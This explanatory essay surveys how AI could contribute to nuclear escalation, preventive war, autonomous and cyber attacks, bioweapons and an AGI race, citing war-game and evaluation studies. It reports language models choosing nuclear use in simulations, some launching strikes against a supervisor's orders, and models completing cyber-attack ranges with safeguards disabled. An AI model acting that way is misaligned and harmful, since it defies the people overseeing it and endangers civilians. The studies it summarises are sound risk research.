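Military AI could cause what Horowitz and colleagues call accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, or inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without realising that it has crossed a rival's red line. An AI's advice could easily cause inadvertent escalation. For example, an AI planning a conventional air campaign might recommend bombing a radar station because it guides enemy fighters, when the enemy also uses the station to detect nuclear missiles. The enemy could then see the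 attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

A state whose rival plans and strikes within minutes will feel pressure to match that speed. It may adopt similar software or authorise local commanders in advance to act without asking. Each side's efforts then leave the other with less time to decide. Even a false belief that the rival decides faster could make leaders act on the first report instead of waiting for a second. Clashes between autonomous weapons could also start before any leader knew about them, adding to the pressure.

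Horowitz and colleagues point out that no known war has begun by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions, and that nuclear states have spent vast sums on preventing unintended escalation. This is good evidence that careful procedures can work. But people developed those procedures for crises in which they had time to talk, and we have little evidence of how well they would work if AI took much of that time away.

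### War games with language models

The danger of relying too heavily on AI depends partly on what the AI recommends. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

Rivera and colleagues published one of the early experiments in 2024. According to Fujimoto and Benz, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for their nations. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare.

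Those models are now far out of date, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not eliminate this behaviour.

Researchers can only tell whether models are more aggressive than people by comparing the two. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

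How aggressive the models were depended on which one the researchers used and how they used it, including whether it wrote out a discussion among the players or simply stated what the team would do. The written discussions lacked real interaction, and the models could not reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences. A more cautious reading of the experiment is that models can be more aggressive than people, depending on the set-up, though Payne describes it as showing that they were significantly more aggressive.

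Payne's own simulation did include nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

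At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 per cent of the games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

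| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

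Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the simulation's accident rule raised to the maximum. Under this rule, nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

The game's rules may explain much of the high rate of nuclear use. A player gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and a large enough gain won the game. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game rewarded aggression and forced some of the escalation. The criticism is fair, but the rules did not dictate what the models did. GPT-5.2 held back in its open-ended games against other models and lost all of them. War on the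 Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about everything he found.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, and depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers involved either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

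GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues asked for single decisions, while an average game in Payne's simulation involved about 31. A player with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each decision would have a 47 per cent chance ($1 - 0.98^{31}$) of using them at least once in 31 decisions. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the rewards for escalation and from each side reacting to the other. A low rate of nuclear use on single questions is therefore less reassuring if leaders consult a model repeatedly during a long crisis.

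The models in the larger experiment were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, their five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect real differences in strategy between countries.

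*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Payne ran all his games in English, so he did not test for this effect.

Simulations cannot show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war, or what a president would do with a model's advice. A model may also treat a simulation as a game to win, since nobody dies in it. These experiments are good evidence that leaders should not trust a single answer from a language model. They are much weaker evidence that models would give worse nuclear advice than people, because the one direct comparison with human experts did not include nuclear weapons.

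### War to stop a rival's AI programme

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because it expects the enemy to strike at any moment. An AI programme could provoke a preventive war before it had produced any weapons. Rivals would only have to believe that it would soon give its owner the power to dominate them.

Such beliefs could easily be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. If AI began to improve itself, a small lead could become overwhelming before other states could catch up. The leading state could promise not to abuse its power, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong enough to break it.

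A state threatened by a rival's AI development might bomb the rival's data centres, or try sabotage, cyberattacks or the assassination of researchers. (Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage to discourage states from racing at all.) If the rival had nuclear weapons, even a limited attack could lead to nuclear war, because the rival might retaliate and both sides might refuse to back down.

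A simple calculation shows what the threatened state's leaders would have to weigh. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival's programme would lead to domination, and $D$ the harm that this would do. Let $r$ be the probability that attacking the programme would lead to nuclear war, and $W$ the harm from that war. If an attack were certain to stop the programme and had no other costs, it would be worthwhile when

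$$rW < qD.$$

Suppose the leaders consider nuclear war ten times as bad as domination. If they put the chance of domination at 50 per cent, they would attack only if the risk of nuclear war were below 5 per cent. If they put it at 10 per cent, the risk of war would have to be below 1 per cent. A real attack would be less attractive than in this example, because it would have other drawbacks and the rival might rebuild.

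Fearon's argument bears on both $q$ and $D$. However rich or well armed AI makes it, a rival cannot safely conquer a nuclear-armed state that can still destroy some of the rival's cities. Such a state has little reason to start a war over a data centre. But the decision would depend on what its leaders believed, as Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the same collection. Leaders who had not heard Fearon's argument, or did not trust it, might see an attack as their last chance.

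According to Mueller, an AI race would cause more wars only if it gave leaders a new motive to use force and deterrence failed to stop them. He suggests that a state could protect its AI programme by hardening and hiding its facilities, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rivals through openness or shared technology. These methods can conflict. A hidden data centre is harder to bomb, but it also makes it harder for rivals to tell how far the programme has progressed, and that uncertainty may frighten them. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to blame.

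The case for expecting a preventive war rests almost entirely on reasoning about incentives, so it is more speculative than the case about automation bias, which people already show with ordinary machines. But even a small chance of such a war would matter, because the United States and China, which have the strongest AI programmes, both have nuclear weapons.

### How AI could steady a crisis

AI could also help prevent nuclear war, most obviously by giving leaders more time. If a warning system could identify a false alarm in one minute instead of five, leaders would have four more minutes before they had to decide. Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and relay leaders' orders accurately. Automation has already improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants.

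AI can also protect the weapons that other AI might find. It could coordinate decoys or steer uncrewed submarines that add to a state's second-strike capability. A state that felt safer would be under less pressure to fire early. But uncrewed submarines with nuclear weapons would create a new risk of losing control, since hackers might take one over, or it might malfunction far from anyone who could stop it.

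In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps suggests that AGI could make relations between states more stable by improving predictions and reducing misunderstandings. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer than a slow and secretive one. In another chapter, Brundage takes nearly the opposite view because he expects haste to make developers careless.

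Much of this disagreement depends on whether rivals who are rushing would be open with each other. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power have strong reasons to hide their progress and their problems. Openness might not always help, either. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, it could make competitors more reckless when a small lead was decisive. Kreps's argument is most convincing if rivals become open before they speed up.

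Calm is not always an advantage in a nuclear crisis. Payne thinks intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and he suggests that AI models may lack this restraint because they reason about nuclear war abstractly. However, Rendall and colleagues note that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mistakes that distort human decisions, and that it could help states monitor arms control agreements.

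His simulation also gives reason to doubt that models would judge their opponents better than people do. In one game, Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only a threat, and all-out nuclear war followed on the same turn. AI is therefore most likely to have a steadying effect in narrower tasks, such as checking alarms and keeping communications open, where people can test the system beforehand and still make the decision themselves.

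### Promises of human control

According to a count that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

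If states keep these promises, no machine will start a nuclear war on its own authority. The promises do much less to address automation bias, because they cover only the final decision, and AI can influence everything that leads up to it. A president could keep the promise while choosing from a list of options an AI had drawn up, in response to an attack that only an AI had detected. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions, but expect that models may still shape the information decision-makers receive.

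Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep its word, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. Such a state would be most tempted to automate its retaliation when it most feared a first strike, and other countries would struggle to tell whether it had. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe this method, say that no comparable test exists for AI.

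## The case that autonomous, cyber and biological weapons could cause mass harm

AI could also help people kill on a large scale without nuclear weapons. Drones that choose their own targets could replace many of the soldiers needed for a massacre. Software agents could shut down power and water supplies, and AI models could help somebody make a contagious pathogen.

Critics of autonomous weapons make three claims that need separate evidence. They say that leaders will start wars more readily if machines do the fighting, that clashes between machines can escalate before anyone can intervene, and that a few people will be able to kill many because the size of an attack will no longer depend on the number of soldiers.

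### Going to war without soldiers

Leaders have to answer for the soldiers who die in their wars, and public support tends to fall as a war goes on and casualties mount. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would remove much of this restraint. Remotely controlled drones already let a state attack without risking its troops, but they need human operators and a radio link that the enemy can jam. A state could use far more drones at once if they needed neither.

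*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. No war has yet been fought mainly with autonomous weapons, so these studies can't draw on evidence from one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments are unsure how well their AI weapons work, and that some may look for a conflict in which to test them.

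But a country that attacks with robots can still lose civilians, because an enemy that finds no soldiers to shoot at may attack its cities instead. Autonomous weapons would therefore make war politically easier mainly against weak opponents that cannot strike back, and much less so between major powers, whose wars are the most likely to kill 100 million people. The weapons could also help the defender, who would lose fewer soldiers by holding out.

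Some people argue that autonomous weapons would make wars less cruel, because machines feel no fear or anger and may aim more precisely. Grey and Segerie doubt that programmers can turn the laws of war into reliable code. Even if they could, a government that used force more often might kill more people in total. Autonomous weapons could plausibly make small wars politically easier to start, which matters for global catastrophe mainly because a small war can draw in larger powers.

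### Escalation at machine speed

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI weapon that patrols a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If the other side's weapons also respond automatically, each response can provoke another. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs amplified an ordinary fall in share prices and wiped a trillion dollars off the market within minutes.

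There is good evidence that AI makes the kind of mistake that could start a flash war. AI systems often perform much worse in conditions unlike those they were trained in, so one that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. The evidence that such a mistake would set off a spiral of escalation is mostly an analogy with automated trading. Armed forces would struggle to test for such a spiral in advance, because they cannot run their weapons against an enemy's secret software.

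How fast a spiral of retaliation could grow depends on how quickly the weapons can respond. Suppose each side answers every attack with one 50% larger. If the first attack involves a single drone, the 24th involves about 11,000. If the drones have to fly 10 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, each response takes six minutes, and the spiral takes more than two hours to reach the 24th attack. Commanders could intervene in that time if they knew what was happening and could still recall their weapons. Cyber weapons that responded within ten seconds would reach the 24th attack in under four minutes.

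Governments may also be more tempted to automate retaliation with cyber weapons than with any other weapons. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues mention suggestions that it might one day strike back without human involvement.

Physical weapons run out of fuel and ammunition. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) compare a single weapon that escapes control to an industrial accident, because it can do only so much damage before it needs resupply. Commanders can also limit where and for how long a weapon may operate. A clash between drones is therefore more likely to end as a deadly border incident than as a global catastrophe, unless leaders decide to continue the fighting, which they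 might do if they believed the other side had attacked on purpose.

### Killing many people with few soldiers

A large massacre has normally needed many participants, some of whom may refuse. With autonomous weapons, one person could in principle launch thousands of them without needing others to agree to kill. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

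If drones cost $500 each and had a 50 per cent chance of killing one person, an attacker who wanted to kill 10,000 people would need 20,000 drones. These would cost $10 million, which a rich terrorist group might be able to find. Killing 100 million people would take 200 million drones and $100 billion, as well as factories to build the drones and a way to move them. The prices are invented, but even if drones cost a tenth as much, a global catastrophe would still cost as much as a large military programme.

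Small battery-powered drones cannot fly far, which adds to the difficulty because the attacker has to bring them close to the victims without being caught. If each weighed a kilogram, 20,000 of them would weigh 20 tonnes. Once an attack began, people would take shelter and police would look for the next shipment.

Defenders cannot rely on jamming, because a fully autonomous drone needs no radio link, but they can shoot drones down or send up their own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list an American anti-drone laser that its maker has demonstrated and a Russian anti-drone vehicle already in service. Such systems may protect a base or a warship, but no country could afford to put them on every street, so a surprise attack on a crowd might succeed even if similar attacks on soldiers usually failed.

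### Autonomy in current wars

Reports that weapons already choose their own targets are hard to confirm because, as Anews notes, public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. A drone that follows a tank after an operator has selected it is less autonomous than one that finds and attacks the tank without human approval, but the two attacks look the same from the ground.

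In the most famous case, a UN panel described fighters retreating in Libya in 2020 as "hunted down and remotely engaged". Hendrycks and colleagues think this was probably the first use of fully autonomous drones in battle. It is unclear from the quoted words whether a person chose the targets.

In Ukraine, Russia has widely used the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say it "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting, while Grey and Segerie mention a computer module for tracking targets, a more modest ability. They also quote a Ukrainian commander who said his side already conducted "fully robotic operations without human intervention". That may be true, but an operation can be robotic without a machine deciding whom to kill.

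Grey and Segerie also describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to the reports they cite, officers set the score above which a person could become a target. Lavender is a serious example of AI being used in decisions to kill, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it only recommends targets.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, based on public information from 2019 to 2024. Armed forces had deployed 14 of them, including several that only advise commanders. Military AI is therefore common, and some weapons can probably attack without human approval. How often they do so is unknown, and nobody has documented a swarm that killed large numbers of people without human direction.

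### Cyberattacks on power and water

In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. An attack like that takes a skilled team. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of a team's work AI can do alone. It gives models a goal inside a "cyber range", a simulated network that they can attack safely.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version did better in May and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding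 past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery.

No one was defending either network. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

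| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

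The attacks on Zero Energy were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.2 Astra run had a median cost of $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker could run the model against a thousand such networks for about $168,000.

But AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A set-up error also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice and remove an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably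 break into any hardened organisation, and noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

Cooling Tower is the more relevant test for power and water companies, although the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts and faced no defenders. Zero Energy represents a company's research network, with no pumps or turbines, but an attacker can sometimes reach machinery through a company's ordinary computers. The results suggest that a well-secured network may no longer be enough to protect a company without people monitoring it.

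Frenos, a security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated industrial systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans about nine times out of ten, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos did not name the models and has a business interest in finding danger, so the figure needs independent confirmation. The article also mentions a real attack in January on a Mexican water utility, in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude to identify the screens that monitored the system but failed to get into the controls.

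Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who argue that events have not borne out the warnings, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is decent evidence that releasing a capable model with safeguards does not quickly lead to disaster. But it is weaker evidence about what a government could do with a model that had no safeguards, because a government might prepare an attack for years and save it for a war.

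Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build autonomous cyber weapons that target electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state power over its rivals. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a cyber version of the Soviet "dead hand". They think a cyber weapon that escaped control could do far more damage than a runaway drone, because software needs no fuel or ammunition and can copy itself.

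In 2025, they considered AI weakest at deciding for itself how to carry out an attack's final objective. AISI's later results suggest that this weakness is shrinking. But the strongest models need large amounts of computing power, so an escaped weapon that relied on one would need more chips and electricity than a hacked laptop could provide.

It is also unclear how many people a cyberattack would kill. Cities can survive a few hours without power, as they did in Ukraine, but many people could die after several weeks without power or clean water. To cause an outage that long, an attacker would have to damage many utilities at once, so that repair crews could not help one another, and keep the systems from recovering. This would take a huge amount of work because utilities use different equipment. AI might do much of this work, but utilities can limit the damage by keeping manual controls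 and spare equipment. A cyberattack could also kill indirectly if the victim blamed the wrong country and retaliated against it.

### Biological weapons

A pathogen can kill far more people than its maker could infect directly, because infected people spread it to others. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. They also cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and fear that AI could multiply this number.

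If each of those 30,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack each year, the annual chance of at least one attempt would be about 3 per cent. If AI raised the number of capable people to 300,000, it would be about 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real odds, and people who gained the ability through AI might be more or less dangerous than trained scientists. But the example shows why it matters whether AI can help beginners.

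Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters.

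Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by.

This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a typical beginner into a capable virologist within two months. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because only nine people completed the sequence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

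Other results suggested that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant in the full group. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

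The trial was easier than a terrorist's task because participants did not have to obtain a laboratory and materials in secret, but harder because a real group could include a trained biologist and spend years on the work. The trial did not test whether AI helps experts, who may be better at spotting its mistakes. AI companies have also released much more capable models since the summer of 2025. The result is therefore reassuring about beginners who used the models of that time, but it provides little evidence about a small team of professionals today.

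### When attackers gain more than defenders

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance for a given weapon can change as both sides invest more, even if they invest equally. In several kinds of conflict, this growth in investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

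Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has $N$ hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker finds $A$ flaws and the defender finds and repairs $D$. As long as neither number exceeds $N$, the attacker can expect to have

$$A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws that still work.

Better search tools help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the defender repairs every one it finds. If each side finds 10, they will usually find different ones, leaving the attacker with about 9. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the defender has repaired all but about 9 of the flaws the attacker found, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none left.

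The same thing can happen on a battlefield. With few troops on each side, an attacker can mass its forces against a gap in the defender's line. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually fill every gap, while the attacker can fit only so many troops into one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early advantage gap exploitation and the defender's later advantage defensive saturation.

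For cyberattacks, their model offers some hope, especially if both sides use similar AI tools and so tend to find the same flaws. But it assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find and that nobody adds new ones during the search. Companies add new flaws with each update, and Grey and Segerie point out that many organisations struggle with even basic security. A water utility that takes six months to install a repair gains little from an AI that found the flaw in a minute. Attackers may therefore keep their advantage against neglected systems long after well-run companies have become safer.

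More investment by both sides does not always favour the defender in the end. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. If an enemy fires 10 missiles, about 2 get through, but if it fires 100, about 20 do, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. The ship can't solve this by firing many more interceptors at once, because they would get in one another's way.

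Garfinkel and Dafoe think a large enough swarm of defending drones might block every approach to a target, because the drones could coordinate their movements, hover around it and destroy several attackers in turn. They call this plausible but far from certain, and they had no combat data to test it with. The argument is also strongest for a compact target, such as a warship. A city has far more approaches to cover, so its defenders would need many more drones to gain the advantage.

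Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later research. Defending against pathogens seems harder than repairing software, because scientists may need months to develop a vaccine and people have to agree to take it. Defences that work against many diseases, such as better masks and wastewater monitoring, avoid some of that delay. But they have to be in place before the attack, and a government may be reluctant to pay for protection against something that has never happened.

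### Which weapons need a state

A drone attack that killed tens of millions of people would almost certainly need a state, or an organisation with comparable factories and transport, but one that killed hundreds or thousands might not. A terrorist group could buy parts, copy software and target an unprotected crowd. Its main difficulty would be getting enough drones within range undetected.

It is harder to say whether cyber weapons need a state's resources, because a criminal can rent or download much of what they require. In the tests by Frenos, the best open-weight models did much worse than commercial ones. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and the strongest American one 5 per cent. A group without a state's help currently has to get around a company's safeguards or accept a weaker model. If open-weight models keep closing the gap, that barrier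 will soon disappear. Long blackouts across a whole country would probably still need a state, because the attacker would have to study many different systems and keep access to them until the attack.

A pathogen is the most likely of these weapons to let a small group cause a global catastrophe. The group would need expertise and a laboratory, but not an army or a factory, because infected people would spread the disease. States have far more biologists and money, but a government that released a contagious disease would also endanger its own citizens. That risk deters most governments, but it would not deter a group like the Tokyo sect, which wanted the world to end.

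## The case for winning the race

Some people who take these dangers seriously conclude that their own country should try harder to win. They expect somebody to build extremely powerful AI whatever they do, and would rather a democracy got there first. Two of their opponents, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument from four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
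2. A state that controls it before its rivals do gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend greatly on who holds that advantage.
4. At least one rival is racing to build it, or probably will.

The argument for racing fails if any of its four premises is false. If AGI were 50 years away, there would be no hurry, and if no rival wanted it, a country could take its time. If AGI did not bring dominance, the losers could catch up later. And if every possible winner would leave the others alone, losing would not be a disaster.

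A state that accepts the premises has reason to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its rivals'. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for both, stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

### Why the leader might dominate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI might arrive around 2027. He argued that a country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, and might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

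Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had at most slightly more troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were rapidly improving itself.

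Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from that example about a war against a country that has them. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons too, for instance by sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles. Fearon doubts that anyone could rely on this kind of disarming strike.

Aschenbrenner thinks it would matter who won because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot or join a coup. Obedient robots would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. He says he fears this partly because he prefers democratic values, and also because he does not know which values are right and trusts free societies to correct their mistakes.

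In 2024 he expected China's government to start racing as hard as it could once it saw what AI could do. He thought it could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American research. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students, notes that he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in whether people think AI will be important, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

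### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner takes the control problem seriously. He thinks developers may need to delay for, say, six months at the most dangerous moment, when AI is rapidly improving itself, to make sure they can still trust it. A country can do this without falling behind only if its lead is large enough.

Supporters of racing argue that a country should hurry now and slow down later, rather than go slowly from the start. They say researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones, and that advanced AI could do much of the safety research itself. If so, a month of safety work just before superintelligence is worth more than a month today.

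Suppose the leader pauses for six months while its rival continues at the same pace. A 12-month lead would shrink to six months, but a four-month lead would disappear and the rival would be ahead. If the rival stole the leader's model just as the pause began and needed a month to get it running, it would have five months to pull ahead, however large the original lead.

| Lead before the delay | Does the rival steal the model? | Leader's position after six months |
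|---|---|---|
| 12 months | No | 6 months ahead |
| 12 months | Yes | 5 months behind |
| 4 months | No | 2 months behind |
| 4 months | Yes | 5 months behind |

The better estimates for early 2026 put Chinese models seven or eight months behind American ones, so a six-month delay would have used up most of the American lead. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so none could stop for six months without another overtaking it. The United States could therefore use its lead to pause only if the companies all stopped together.

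Theft of an AI model is a serious possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, the highest of which would let a company withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to get them to level four. A thief would still need chips to run the model. If the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, it could run about 16 copies of a model for each one China could run.

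### A coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader version of the strategy. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, protect its own supply of chips, and deny its adversaries chips and chip-making machines.

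The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this plan is against the United States' own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics.

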